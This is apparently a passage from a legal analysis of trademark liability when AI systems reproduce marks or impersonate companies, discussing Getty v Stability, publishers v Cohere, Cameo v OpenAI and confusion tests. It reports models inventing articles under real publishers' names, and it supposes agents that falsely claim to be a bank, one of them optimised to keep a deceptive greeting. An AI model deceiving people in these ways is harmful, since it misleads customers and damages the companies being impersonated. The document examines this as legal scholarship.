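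The judge's reasoning is most persuasive for DreamStudio, Stability's website, and for its developer platform, which lets other companies' software send requests to Stability's computers. Stability ran the model for both services, took payment and could screen requests and results. Her reasoning is less persuasive for people who downloaded version 2 and ran it at home. Stability could neither see nor stop the pictures they made, which are hard to describe as its own commercial communication. The judge acknowledged that Stability had less control over downloaded copies, but held that training the model and writing the code were enough.

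She did not extend this to everyone who had helped to create the model. CompVis, an academic research group in Munich, had published version 1 on its own pages at GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. Stability had donated the computing power, announced the release and linked to the pages, but it was not liable for those downloads because CompVis had made them available.

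The ruling fits unprompted impersonation fairly well. Suppose a general-purpose assistant has learned from thousands of transcripts of Northgate's support chats and, as a result, tells a customer who asks about mortgage rates that it works for Northgate. The customer did not ask for the false identity, and the developer chose the transcripts. Under the English reasoning, the developer has used the mark.

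The Getty judgment gives much less guidance on impersonation that a user requests. Getty had agreed before trial not to rely on pictures generated from prompts containing its marks, and the judge thought users might well feel responsible for a result they had deliberately sought. Someone who tells a chatbot to play a Northgate employee, reads the reply and closes the window has probably not used the mark in trade, and it would be odd to say the developer had. If a deployer puts the same instruction into an agent that serves the public, the deployer is making the communication.

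### What users made of the watermarks

The judge also had to decide how an average consumer would understand the watermark. She identified three kinds of consumer, according to how they reached the model:

- People who downloaded it were technically skilled, and would read the notes published with it.
- People who used the developer platform had good but lesser technical knowledge.
- People who used DreamStudio needed no special knowledge, and many would not know how the model had been trained.

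She expected all of them to look at their pictures with at least moderate care. Getty proposed a fourth group, people shown a watermarked picture by somebody else, but she found no realistic evidence that users pass on pictures they regard as spoiled.

The skilled users would mostly understand that the watermark came from the training data, so they would not think Getty had supplied the picture. The judge found that a significant proportion would nevertheless suppose Getty had licensed its photographs to Stability for training. DreamStudio users might believe that too, or might think the picture itself came from Getty. Either belief was enough for confusion, because the law covers mistakes about an economic link as well as about who made something.

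The direct evidence of confusion was thin. In October 2022 an American user wrote to Getty about iStock marks on his pictures, asking whether he could legally use them and how Stable Diffusion licensed material. When Getty replied that there was no connection, he answered that he had "kind of assumed as much". The judge still counted his first message as evidence of confusion, and she was entitled to rely largely on her own assessment.

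Her finding means that people who understand exactly why a model produces a company's mark can still be confused about whether the company agreed to it. Similarly, a caller who knows that she is talking to an AI system may recognise its synthetic voice as that of Northgate's spokeswoman and reasonably assume that the spokeswoman sold the recordings.

Stability also argued that trademarks usually help people choose a product, whereas its users saw the watermark only after they had chosen Stable Diffusion. The judge thought this argument could not be sustained after the Supreme Court's decision in *Iconix v. Dream Pairs*, a case about footwear.

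### What Getty won

Under British law, if a defendant uses an identical sign for identical goods or services, the court presumes that confusion is likely. If the sign is only similar, the owner has to prove that confusion is likely. The iStock watermarks from version 1 were clear enough to count as identical. The best example of a Getty Images watermark from real use, on a picture of a Japanese temple garden, appeared to read "imaiges". The judge thought an average consumer would notice the extra letter, so Getty had to prove likely confusion for that picture, which it did.

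| Stable Diffusion version | iStock watermark | Getty Images watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, through Stability's own services | Infringement, as an identical sign and also through likely confusion | No infringement found; Getty made no arguments about suitable pictures |
| Version 2.1 | Claim failed; no evidence of real use | Infringement through likely confusion |
| XL and 1.6 | Claim failed; no evidence of real use | Claim failed; no evidence of real use |

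Getty was partly responsible for the gap in the top row. After seeing the draft judgment, it asked the judge to consider 17 more pictures made with the phrase "news photo". She refused because Getty could have raised them at trial.

Getty also claimed that the watermarks weakened the distinctiveness of its marks, whether or not they confused anyone. The claim failed because Getty had not shown how many infringing pictures existed or that they had changed anyone's buying habits. Stability held more than 243 million pictures generated on DreamStudio, but Getty decided not to ask for them after Stability's lawyers warned of the cost. The court later refused permission to appeal on the trademark points.

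The findings are narrow. A conventional infringer puts the same logo on every box, so a court can compare the logo with the mark once. A generative model produces a different sign each time, and the judge said that one infringing watermark did not prove that the next would infringe. A company complaining about a chatbot would face the same problem, because the chatbot might claim to be the company's official assistant in one conversation, hint at a connection in another, and correctly deny any connection in a third.

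### Invented articles under real names

Nine days after the Getty judgment, Judge McMahon allowed a similar American claim to proceed. Fourteen publishers, including The Atlantic, Forbes, the Guardian and Politico, had sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models called Command to businesses. Most of the case concerns copyright, but the publishers also brought trademark claims over articles they never wrote.

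Command can look up current web pages before it answers. According to the complaint, when that feature is off and a user asks for a particular article, Command often makes up the text and presents it under the publisher's name. The publishers say readers will mistake the invented article for the real one.

Cohere denied that it had used the marks in commerce. It argued that its customers buy access to a model rather than any particular answer, and that only the person who asks sees each answer. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this argument for two reasons. Cohere offers a free online trial to win paying customers, so a mark that appears in the trial appears in the promotion of its services. The false articles might also keep readers from visiting or subscribing to the publishers' own sites. WhenU's victory did not help Cohere because WhenU had never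 displayed the marks.

The argument from the free trial covers only part of the business. Some customers run Command on their own computers under negotiated contracts, and an invented article that appears there promotes nothing. The argument from lost readers would cover more of the business, but it treats harm to the publishers as evidence of use, and a defendant can harm a trademark owner without using the mark. The English judge's focus on who controls the output may be easier to apply when a model runs outside the developer's website.

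Users also played a different part in Cohere's case than in Stability's. Nobody asked Stable Diffusion for a watermark, but a person who asks Command for an article from The Atlantic is asking for something with The Atlantic's name on it. Still, she wanted a real article. She chose the name, Command made up the text, and the false statement comes from combining them. It seems right to attribute that statement to the company supplying the model.

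Cohere also relied on nominative fair use, which lets people refer to a branded product by its name as long as they don't suggest a false connection with the brand. It said it was only labelling what the user had requested. The publishers replied that, by that reasoning, a seller could label any handbag Chanel. McMahon agreed that the doctrine does not allow a company to attribute its own goods falsely to somebody else. She wrote in a heading that the doctrine does not apply, but in the text she was only "doubtful" that it applied to these facts and said she would not decide the point yet.

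McMahon left most other questions undecided too, because Cohere had only moved to dismiss. Like Oetken in the Lovo case, she took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and asked only whether they stated a plausible claim. She has not found that Command invents articles under these names in ordinary use, that readers believe them, or that Cohere is liable. Her ruling allows the publishers to demand Cohere's documents and try to prove their case.

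Getty's experience suggests that this could be difficult. Cohere objected that the publishers had not shown it using their marks with a real person. McMahon held that examples collected by a plaintiff's investigators are enough for a complaint. She also held that the publishers did not have to identify a confused reader yet, because they alleged that the marks in Command's answers were indistinguishable from their own. At Getty's trial, most of the examples its own lawyers had generated carried very little weight. The publishers will have a stronger case if they can obtain records of what Cohere's customers asked and received, the sort of evidence Getty decided it did not need.

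McMahon thought confusion especially likely because publishers have announced deals licensing their content to other AI companies. The English judge had made a similar point about consumers who assume that a company like Getty must have agreed. As such deals become more common, more people will take a real name on an AI system's output as a sign of permission and be misled when none was given.

Other publishers have made similar accusations. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Indian news agency's allegation that ChatGPT attributed fabricated interviews to it, and the Chicago Tribune's complaint about invented material from the AI search company Perplexity. Encyclopaedia Britannica has also sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT attributes made-up text to it.

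### When a customer does the impersonating

In the Northgate example, the rival lender supplied the false identity, not the developer whose model it licensed, and the lender is plainly using the mark. Northgate might still prefer to sue the developer, which may have more money and can switch the agent off.

Under US law, contributory liability can make one company responsible for another's trademark infringement. The main test comes from *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982). Generic drug makers had sold capsules in the same colours as a branded medicine, and some pharmacists had put the brand's name on the bottles. The Supreme Court said that a supplier is responsible if it intentionally induces others to infringe or continues to supply someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing.

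In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller Tiffany complained that eBay's sellers were offering many counterfeits. eBay knew about the problem in general, but it removed the listings that Tiffany reported. The Second Circuit held that general knowledge was not enough, and that Tiffany had to prove eBay knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, which particular listings were infringing.

The developer's liability in the Northgate example would therefore probably begin with a letter from Northgate. Every large developer knows that some customers will misuse its models, but under *Tiffany* that knowledge alone does not make it liable. If Northgate sends recordings of the calls and names the lender, the developer knows about a particular infringer, and if it then keeps running the lender's agent, its conduct fits the wording of *Inwood*. Northgate would not need to send a letter if the developer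 had encouraged the practice, for instance by advertising ready-made voices for posing as well-known banks.

This assumes that the developer can stop supplying the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can close the lender's account, but one that has published the weights for anyone to download can no longer withhold them, so a letter sent afterwards would achieve little. Contributory liability is therefore weakest for the models that are hardest to control. The Getty ruling partly fills this gap, because it held Stability directly liable for a watermark that a downloaded copy might produce, but only when the user had not asked for it.

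Plaintiffs also have to allege the right kind of liability. Getty alleged only that Stability itself had infringed, and expressly gave up any argument that Stability shared liability with the academics who released version 1. The High Court of Justice observed that a company is not directly liable for someone else's act merely because it paid for, directed or even procured that act. The publishers suing Cohere accuse it of contributing to others' infringement only in their copyright claims. In their trademark claims, they allege that Cohere itself uses the marks, so they don't have to prove what Cohere knew about any particular answer.

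### How far a developer can keep a brand out

What a developer can do matters whether liability rests on control or on failing to act after a warning. In September 2026 Ożóg and colleagues tested ways to stop language models from naming a brand while keeping their general knowledge about its products. They chose 20 famous brands, four each from cars, drinks, food, sportswear and technology, and wrote more than 5,300 prompts. These included ordinary requests for product recommendations, quoted slogans, descriptions of distinctive designs and questions about a company's history.

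The researchers used four freely available models, all fairly small by current standards, and a fifth to judge the answers. The fifth model recorded whether each answer named the brand and whether it contained other recognisable cues, such as Coca-Cola's contoured bottle and red label. It also checked how well the other models still answered unrelated questions.

They compared three kinds of remedy. One was a fixed instruction telling the model not to name the brand. Another was retraining the model to forget the brand, for which they tried four published methods. The third was their own method, MUTE, which searches for a better instruction. A separate model writes up to 24 candidate instructions, the system tests them, and the five best serve as the starting point for the next round, up to a total of 96. Each candidate gets a score, F, based on the share of answers that leak the brand, L,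 and the share of unrelated questions answered correctly, R:

F = 2(1 − L)R / ((1 − L) + R)

An instruction scores well under the formula only if it does well on both counts. If the model leaks the brand in 10 per cent of answers and gets every unrelated question right, the instruction scores about 0.95. An instruction that makes the model refuse everything scores zero because the model answers no questions correctly, even though it leaks nothing.

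The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four models.

| Method | Answers naming the brand | Answers with other recognisable cues |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 47–60% | 37–42% |
| Fixed instruction | 3–20% | 20–23% |
| Retraining (four methods) | 35–59% | 23–43% |
| MUTE | 1–9% | 10–22% |

Retraining had surprisingly little effect, while a plain written instruction removed most of the names. A deployer can write such an instruction too, so a company that runs a shopping assistant on somebody else's model can't easily say that only the developer could have kept a brand's name out of the answers.

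The other recognisable cues were harder to remove. On one model, MUTE left them in 22 per cent of answers, slightly more than the fixed instruction did. MUTE also lowered that model's score on general world knowledge from 64 to 51 per cent. An assistant that has stopped saying "Northgate" might still use the bank's slogans and greetings, and customers might still recognise them.

These figures measure mentions, and most mentions of a brand are lawful and useful, such as naming Coca-Cola when someone asks about soft drinks. The study did not test whether a model would claim to work for a company. It also does not guarantee that the method withstands users who try to defeat it, and a fraudster who runs an open model can delete the instruction.

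MUTE also needs a separate search for each brand and each model, 80 in all for this study. A developer could do that for a few companies that had complained, but could hardly do it for every bank, let alone every person with a recognisable voice. Stability's task was easier, because an image generator loses nothing of value if it never learns to draw a Getty watermark. A useful assistant has to be able to explain what Northgate is, so the developer can realistically aim only to stop it from claiming to be Northgate.

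## The multi-factor test, applied factor by factor to an AI impersonator

Once a plaintiff shows that it has a protectable mark and that the defendant used it, the court must decide whether people were likely to be confused. American judges use a list of factors to decide this. The simplest case is point-of-sale confusion, as in a version of the Northgate example where the rival lender's agent never corrects itself and callers agree to loans over the phone believing Northgate is the lender.

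### Two lists of eight factors

Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors, but the lists overlap heavily. The two best known come from the Second Circuit's *Polaroid v. Polarad Electronics* (1961) and the Ninth Circuit's *AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats* (1979). In the first, Polaroid, the camera company, objected to an electronics firm's use of the name Polarad. The court set out the factors that New York judges still use, but ruled against Polaroid because it had waited too long to sue. In the second, AMF, which made Slickcraft boats, sued the maker of Sleekcraft boats.

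| *Polaroid* factors | *Sleekcraft* factors |
|---|---|
| Strength of the plaintiff's mark | Strength of the plaintiff's mark |
| Similarity of the two marks | Similarity of the two marks |
| Proximity of the products | Proximity or relatedness of the goods |
| Likelihood that the plaintiff will "bridge the gap" by entering the defendant's market | Likelihood that either company will expand its product line |
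| Actual confusion | Evidence of actual confusion |
| Defendant's good faith in adopting the mark | Defendant's intent in selecting the mark |
| Sophistication of the buyers | Type of goods and the care buyers take |
| Quality of the defendant's product | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Marketing channels |

### How judges weigh the factors

Judges say which side each factor favours and then form an overall view, rather than counting the factors on each side. In *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), a ruling about the name of an OpenAI video feature, Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes an earlier description of the *Sleekcraft* factors as "an adaptable proxy for consumer confusion, not a rote checklist". A plaintiff can lose on several factors and still win if its evidence on the others is strong.

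Each factor is evidence of what buyers would believe, and its weight depends on the others. An airline and a maker of taps both trade as Delta in the United States, but hardly anybody supposes that the airline makes taps. If a second airline took the name, the same similarity would probably settle the case. In *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc.* (2025), a dispute over the name of OpenAI's planned AI devices, the Ninth Circuit said that the similarity of the marks and the relatedness of the goods are the two factors that "always" matter.

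The best evidence of how judges apply the factors is Barton Beebe's *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006). Beebe recorded how judges ruled on each factor in the 331 reported federal trial court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that made substantial use of a multi-factor test. A few factors largely determined the results. Similarity of the marks mattered most, and a plaintiff who lost on it almost always lost the case. Intent mattered more than the doctrine suggests it should, and judges who found bad faith nearly always found likely confusion as well. Judges then tended to bring the less important factors into line with the result, a habit Beebe called stampeding.

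Lim (2022), in *Trademark Confusion Simplified*, reaches a similar view from such studies and from experimental psychology. Trial judges, he writes, total up a few factors "on a mental ledger", and the full list serves mainly to make the result look coherent. Inconsistency especially worries him, and he compares trademark cases with asylum cases in one Miami courthouse, where one judge granted 88 per cent of applications and another 5 per cent. He proposes focusing the test on three core factors, adding two safe harbours for defendants, and using AI to help courts weigh the evidence. He would not rely on the strength of the mark or the sophistication of the buyers.

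Beebe's findings are correlations, so they cannot show whether a finding of bad faith persuades judges that confusion is likely or whether judges who already think so look for bad faith. They do suggest that similarity and intent would decide an impersonation case. When an AI system announces itself as Northgate, similarity is easy to prove, but intent can be very hard to prove if nobody told the system to use that name.

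### The British and European approach

British courts use the global assessment, a method that the Court of Justice of the European Union developed mainly in *Sabel v Puma* (1997), *Canon* (1998) and *Lloyd Schuhfabrik* (1999). The judge considers all relevant factors from the viewpoint of an average consumer, who rarely has the chance to compare two marks side by side and must rely on an imperfect memory of one. The judge compares the marks' appearance, sound and meaning, and gives most weight to the overall impression and to the parts that stand out.

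European courts weigh the factors against one another and have no fixed list. Under their interdependence principle, marks that are only slightly alike can still cause confusion if the goods are very similar, and very similar marks can cause confusion even if the goods are less alike. A distinctive mark gets wider protection than a less distinctive one. The consumer has to believe that the goods come from the same company or from economically linked companies, so it isn't enough that one mark calls the other to mind.

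British law differs from the American lists in two ways that matter for AI impersonation. First, similarity between the goods or services is a condition of the claim, not just a factor, so a plaintiff who shows none cannot make up for it with other factors, though marks with a reputation have separate protection. Second, the defendant's intent is not a regular part of the assessment. British judges treat a deliberate attempt to deceive as some evidence that the deception worked, but the absence of such intent does not help the defendant. An AI system that takes on a company's name without anyone's instruction is therefore easier to deal with under British law than under American law. The judge in the Getty case could find confusion over Stable Diffusion's watermarks without asking whether Stability wanted them there.

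### *Cameo v. OpenAI*

An American judge has applied all eight *Sleekcraft* factors to a product that generates AI likenesses. Cameo runs a website where fans pay celebrities to record short personal videos, such as birthday greetings. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI announced a version of its video generator Sora with a feature, also named "cameo", that let people create a realistic likeness of themselves and make it available to other users. The investor Mark Cuban and the boxer Jake Paul offered videos through both companies. Cameo asked OpenAI to rename the feature, OpenAI refused, and Cameo sued on 28 October.

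Lee granted a temporary restraining order on 21 November, finding that five factors favoured Cameo. The names were identical. The US Patent and Trademark Office had registered one of Cameo's marks without asking for proof of secondary meaning, which was evidence that the mark was distinctive. The services were closely related, because a birthday greeting from Cuban made with Sora might look just like one he had recorded himself. Buyers of short, entertaining videos were ordinary members of the public with no good way to check whether the two companies were partners. Cameo also had slight evidence that people had actually confused the two companies, since some had tagged its accounts in posts about Sora videos and at least one customer had sent it a question about Sora.

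She treated marketing channels, product expansion and intent as neutral. She said that intent depends heavily on the facts and that a plaintiff does not need to prove it.

OpenAI pointed out that Sora stamped its own name and logo on videos of real people. Lee answered that viewers might still assume that Cameo had licensed its name to OpenAI or partnered with it. Cameo had argued that this assumption was natural, given OpenAI's publicised deals with companies such as Walmart and The Washington Post. Judges reasoned similarly about Getty's watermarks and the articles that Cohere's model invented. OpenAI also argued that it was using "cameo" only in its dictionary sense. But the definitions it cited described brief appearances by prominent actors, and Sora's feature also made videos of ordinary people and their pets. Lee added that if the word now had a wider meaning online, people might have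 learned that meaning from Cameo.

On 14 February 2026 she replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the lawsuit continues (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). Because the same celebrities appeared on both services, she wrote, "the two products may be indistinguishable to the consuming public" (quoted in Wong, *OpenAI blocked from using Cameo name for its AI video features*). OpenAI filed a notice of appeal on 11 March (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit*, 2026). It closed Sora the same month, and on 16 April it asked to withdraw the appeal for that reason (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown*, 2026). The injunction therefore stands, and no higher court has ruled on it.

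The case concerned the product's name, not an impersonation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025) barred OpenAI from calling any feature of Sora "Cameo", "Kameo" or anything confusingly similar. It did not stop Sora from generating videos of Mark Cuban, who, like Paul, had agreed to let users put him in them. OpenAI renamed the feature "Characters", as Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI must stop using ‘Cameo’ term, judge rules* (2026) notes, and could go on offering it. Neither order would have helped a celebrity who was faked with Sora without consent.

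The dispute over OpenAI's devices was also about a name. IYO, a start-up developing a computer worn in the ear, sued after OpenAI and the designer Jony Ive announced a hardware venture called IO. IYO alleged reverse confusion, in which the newcomer is so much better known that people take the older, smaller company for an offshoot or a copycat. Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that six factors favoured IYO and two were neutral. None of the 16 findings across the two cases favoured OpenAI. OpenAI may simply have picked names that were too close to other people's, but Beebe's stampede would produce the same pattern.

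### Similarity and strength

Judges compare marks by sight, sound and meaning. The rival's agent says "Northgate", so the marks match exactly on all three. Spelling the name "Northgait" would not help a rival that deals with customers by phone, because callers would hear the same name and never see the spelling. In the IYO case, the Ninth Circuit noted that "IO" and "IYO" differ by one letter and sound the same.

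The similarity factor is easy to apply to AI impersonators because their purpose is to imitate. It takes more work when the wording changes between conversations, because a judge then has to compare each version with the bank's mark, as in the Getty case.

The strength of the mark also matters in AI impersonation. Judges ask how distinctive the mark is in itself and how many people know it. Generic words such as "bank" are the weakest, and nobody can own them. Descriptive words come next, then suggestive ones, which hint at the product. The strongest marks are invented words and ordinary words with no connection to the product, such as "Northgate" for loans. Northgate is also well known through its advertising. Fame may also make unprompted impersonation more likely, because models most easily reproduce common names, which people are also readiest to trust.

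The spokeswoman needs a different version of the list, and the Ninth Circuit has written one. In the Vanna White case, it held that a celebrity's persona is her mark, and it took the mark's strength to mean how widely the public recognises her. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a group of surfers sued over an old photograph of them in a clothing catalogue. The court narrowed the question of strength to how well the product's target customers would know the plaintiffs, and replaced the relatedness of the goods with the connection between the plaintiffs' fame and the defendant's product. The spokeswoman does well under this version because the people calling about Northgate loans have heard her, even if most Americans haven't, and she is known for talking about those loans.

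### Careful customers

People usually take more care over a loan than over a birthday video, and judges normally treat careful buyers as harder to confuse. In the IYO case, OpenAI pointed out that IYO's device cost $999 and required a custom fitting and an ear-cleaning appointment. Judge Thompson thought this evidence might help OpenAI and moved the buyer-care factor to neutral.

The reasoning assumes that a careful customer will discover the truth. With goods on a shelf she usually does, because she reads the small print on the box and finds another company's name. But when a careful caller asks the agent whether it is really Northgate, it says yes. When she asks about overdraft fees, it gives her Northgate's fees, which are on the bank's website. The longer she checks, the more convinced she may become. The fake Gemini assistant that sold "Google Coin" worked in much the same way.

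For an AI impersonator, price is a poor guide to the risk of confusion. Lee came closer to the right question when she asked whether the public had any meaningful way to tell Cameo's videos from OpenAI's. The usual care of Northgate's customers should count in the rival's favour if they can easily check an agent, for instance by opening the bank's own app, but not if they can only question the agent itself.

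Marketing channels need similar treatment. Nearly every company now advertises online, so the Ninth Circuit gives this factor "little to no weight". But how a customer reaches an impersonator can matter a great deal. Someone who dials what looks like the number on her bank card and reaches the rival's agent has good reason to believe the greeting, while someone who clicks a banner on a gambling site has less. The test should therefore compare the route the customer took with the routes that ordinarily lead only to the bank.

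### Whose intent counts

The rival lender wrote the greeting and had the spokeswoman's voice cloned, so the intent factor favours Northgate as strongly as it can. Judges count intent mainly because a trader who sets out to deceive customers presumably knows them well enough to succeed.

Judges differ over what it takes for intent to count. Thompson counted it in IYO's favour because people at OpenAI and IO had met IYO and seen its products before they announced their own name. Five months earlier, Lee, a judge in the same court, had declined to give OpenAI's intent any weight. Judging by Beebe's evidence, Lee's approach is unusual in practice, since findings on intent so often matched the outcome.

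If a general-purpose assistant claims to be Northgate without anyone's instruction, there is no such intent. A court cannot cross-examine the model about its motives, and the developer may not have wanted it to make the claim. Judges could instead look at what the developer and deployer knew and what they did about it: the instructions they gave, the tests they ran before release, the complaints they received, and how quickly they acted on them.

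Ignoring a known fault may be blameworthy, but it is weaker evidence than bad faith that callers believed the false greeting. Bad faith is useful evidence because the deceiver chose a method he expected to work, while a developer who ignores complaints has not chosen a way to deceive anyone.

In one situation, a court could infer likely confusion without finding that anyone meant to deceive. Suppose the rival lender never mentions Northgate in its instructions but keeps adjusting its agent to close more loans. The agent tries many openings, and the lender's software keeps the ones after which more customers sign. If the software keeps "I'm calling from Northgate," it does so because the line worked on customers. The record of the adjustments would then be better evidence of likely confusion than most admissions of intent, and it would also show that the lender profited from the false name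 while deliberately not checking what its agent said.

### What happened in private chats

Plaintiffs don't have to prove actual confusion, but evidence of it helps them. The usual evidence is misdirected letters, calls to the wrong company, and complaints about someone else's product. Cameo had similar evidence in its mistagged posts and misdirected inquiry, but Lee gave them only slight weight because there were so few. In the IYO case there were no customers yet, so the Ninth Circuit accepted the reaction of IYO's investors to OpenAI's announcement as a partial substitute for evidence of customer confusion.

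An impersonator that talks to people one at a time leaves fewer traces of this sort, because nobody else hears the call. Customers who never learn the truth don't complain, so the most successful impersonation produces the least evidence. Northgate might notice only when borrowers ring to discuss loans it never made. A court would be wrong to infer from a lack of complaints that nobody was fooled, especially in the months before the first repayment falls due.

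The rival's own records could more than fill the gap. Unlike shoppers taking a box off the shelf, callers often say what they believe. A caller who says "I've banked with you for twenty years" shows who she thinks is providing the service at the moment she makes her decision, and the rival's computers probably kept her words. Northgate would have to request the records during the lawsuit, and the court would have to protect the callers' financial details. The court would also need some assurance that the rival handed over a fair sample, because a dozen confused callers among 50,000 would prove very little.

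### Surveys

American plaintiffs with little direct evidence of confusion often commission a survey. The most common format is named after a 1976 case about Eveready batteries and Ever-Ready lamps. Interviewers show people the defendant's product and ask who they think puts it out and why. They now usually also ask whether that company is connected with, or has permission from, anyone else.

Some people will name a famous company whatever they see. A good survey therefore has a control group, whose members see the same product without the disputed feature. Subtracting the control group's rate from the test group's gives the net confusion:

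net confusion = test group's rate − control group's rate

Suppose Northgate's expert plays a recording of the rival's agent to 200 people considering a loan. Afterwards, 110 (55 per cent) say that the agent belongs to Northgate or has its approval. Another 200 hear the same script with an invented bank's name and a different voice, and 30 (15 per cent) still mention Northgate. Subtracting the second percentage from the first gives a net confusion rate of 40 per cent.

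Subtracting the control group's confusion rate can lower the result considerably. IYO's expert, Mark Keegan, reported total confusion of 62.3 per cent but net confusion of 24 per cent. About 38 per cent of the control group must therefore have given answers that counted as confusion, so most of the total had some cause other than the feature under test.

Courts have no fixed threshold for survey evidence of confusion. In *Exxon v. Texas Motor Exchange* (1980), the Fifth Circuit accepted about 15 per cent as evidence of likely confusion. In *Henri's Food Products v. Kraft* (1983), the Seventh Circuit thought 7.6 per cent weighed against likely confusion. Net figures above 25 per cent usually give the plaintiff solid support, and figures below 10 per cent usually help the defendant. IYO told the court that 15 per cent was the standard threshold, but Thompson did not adopt it.

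Much of the argument is about whom the expert surveyed and what the respondents saw. OpenAI objected that Keegan had left out OpenAI's name and logo, which buyers would see on a real device, and that more than 35 per cent of respondents had household incomes below $50,000, though the device cost about $1,000. Thompson acknowledged that the choice of respondents might be a flaw. But OpenAI had offered no survey of its own, and she did not think she had to decide whether the method was accurate so early in the case. The factor favoured IYO only slightly. British judges are much warier of surveys. Since *Interflora v Marks & Spencer* (2012), a party has needed the court's permission to rely on one and must show that it is likely to be worth its cost.

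A confusion survey is harder to design for an AI agent than for a box of soap, because everyone surveyed can look at the same box, but no two callers have the same conversation. If an expert plays one recording to everybody, the other side will object that it wasn't typical. If she lets each person talk to the agent, each of them in effect takes a different survey. The fairest method would be to draw a random sample of real conversations from the rival's records and play each to several people, so that the result covers the ordinary range of what the agent says.

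Northgate's agent-impostor imitates both a name and a voice, so a single control that changes both cannot show which one fooled people. Two more groups would separate the effects. One would hear the bank's name in an unfamiliar voice, and the other would hear the spokeswoman's voice with the name of an invented bank. The bank and the spokeswoman have separate claims, so if the voice alone adds almost nothing to the rate of confusion, her claim is weakened even though the bank's is not.

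### Impersonators with nothing to sell

The remaining factors compare the businesses, and they cause no difficulty in the rival lender's case. Goods and services are related when they are complementary, similar in use, or sold to the same kinds of buyer. Northgate and its rival both lend money, so their services are related and there is no gap to bridge. The quality of the rival's loans, a factor only under *Polaroid*, could go either way, because poor loans would damage Northgate's reputation while good ones would give customers less reason to suspect anything. Northgate should win easily in any of these courts because its mark is well known and the rival deliberately used an identical name to offer the same service.

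Now suppose the impostor offers no loans and only wants passwords. It has no services to compare with Northgate's, so the bank has no evidence for one of the two factors that the Ninth Circuit says always matter. Under the British rule, the bank's claim might fail before the court reaches the global assessment. Yet the callers are just as mistaken as before, and probably worse off.

A judge could avoid this problem by comparing the bank's services with what the impostor pretended to offer, which was also banking. That gives a sensible result for password thieves, but the factor would then always be met, since anyone who impersonates a bank pretends to offer banking. The approach works less well when the impostor uses a famous name to sell something the real company has never sold. A judge might well call search engines and digital coins unrelated, even though the buyers of Google Coin were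 deceived.

The Google Coin case suggests why relatedness misleads. In an ordinary trademark dispute, neither company has claimed a connection with the other, so the judge has to guess whether buyers would assume one, as with the boats Slickcraft and Sleekcraft. How closely related the products are is good evidence for that guess. An AI impersonator states the connection outright, so the judge has to decide whether people would believe it. The judge would learn more about that from how the agent replied when a caller doubted it, and from whether the caller had a quick way to check, than from what else the agent had for sale.

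## Initial interest confusion: a false identity corrected before the deal

In the Northgate example, the rival lender's agent names its real owner in the fifth message, before anyone borrows. Northgate therefore needs a court that will count confusion that was corrected before the loan. Most federal appeals courts will do so in some circumstances, under the doctrine of initial interest confusion, though they disagree about which circumstances qualify. Some scholars want the courts to drop the doctrine.

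### Steinway and Steinweg

Lawyers usually trace the doctrine to the Second Circuit's *Grotrian, Helfferich, Schulz, Th. Steinweg Nachf. v. Steinway & Sons* (1975), a dispute between two piano makers. Heinrich Steinweg began making pianos in Germany in 1835, emigrated to New York in 1850 and changed his name to Steinway. A son who had stayed behind later sold his own piano business to three employees, one of them named Grotrian, and their company eventually exported pianos to the United States as "Grotrian-Steinweg". The pianos cost thousands of dollars, and the company argued that nobody had ever bought one believing it was a Steinway.

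The judges declined to hold that Steinway had to prove confusion at the time of purchase. They said the harm was that a buyer who heard the name and assumed some connection with Steinway would consider the piano for that reason. The trial judge had said that the buyer, once interested, might satisfy himself that the cheaper piano was at least as good.

The Second Circuit tied this to "the circumstances of this case", which weighed against Grotrian. The pianos competed directly. Grotrian's brochures copied Steinway's slogan almost word for word and taught English speakers to pronounce the name suspiciously like "Steinway". One dealer called the piano a "German Steinway". The judges also accepted a survey of people who had already bought a Grotrian-Steinweg as evidence of confusion, so some buyers apparently still believed in a connection after they paid. That makes the case a weaker precedent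 for mistakes corrected before purchase than its later reputation suggests.

The same court dealt with a corrected mistake more directly in *Mobil Oil v. Pegasus Petroleum* (1987). Mobil's mark was a flying horse, and an oil trading company had named itself Pegasus. Customers would generally learn that the companies were unconnected well before they signed anything. The court still found infringement, because an oil trader might take a cold call from Pegasus that he would otherwise have refused.

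### The wrong exit

The doctrine moved online with the Ninth Circuit's *Brookfield Communications, Inc. v. West Coast Entertainment Corporation* (1999). Brookfield sold a film database called MovieBuff. West Coast, a chain of more than 500 video rental shops, planned a similar database at moviebuff.com. The judges thought that address would probably cause ordinary confusion. Brookfield also wanted to keep its mark out of West Coast's metatags, the hidden descriptions that search engines then used to match pages to searches.

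If West Coast put "MovieBuff" in its metatags, a search for Brookfield's product would also bring up westcoastvideo.com. The judges accepted that the address and the name on the page made it hard to believe that visitors would mistake whose site they had reached. They still prohibited the metatags because some visitors would settle for West Coast's database, and West Coast would then profit from goodwill that Brookfield had built.

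To explain this, they imagined that Blockbuster, another video chain, had put up a highway sign directing drivers to a West Coast shop at Exit 7. The shop at Exit 7 is really a Blockbuster, and West Coast is at Exit 8. Drivers leave the highway, look for West Coast, give up and rent from Blockbuster. They know whose shop they are in, but the false sign brought them there.

Zweihorn (2006), in *Searching for Confusion*, thinks this is a bad analogy. Customers misled by a sign spend time and effort before they discover their mistake, while someone who reaches the wrong website loses very little. Blockbuster's sign also makes a false statement to drivers, whereas West Coast's metatags made none to people searching, who saw the company's true name in the results.

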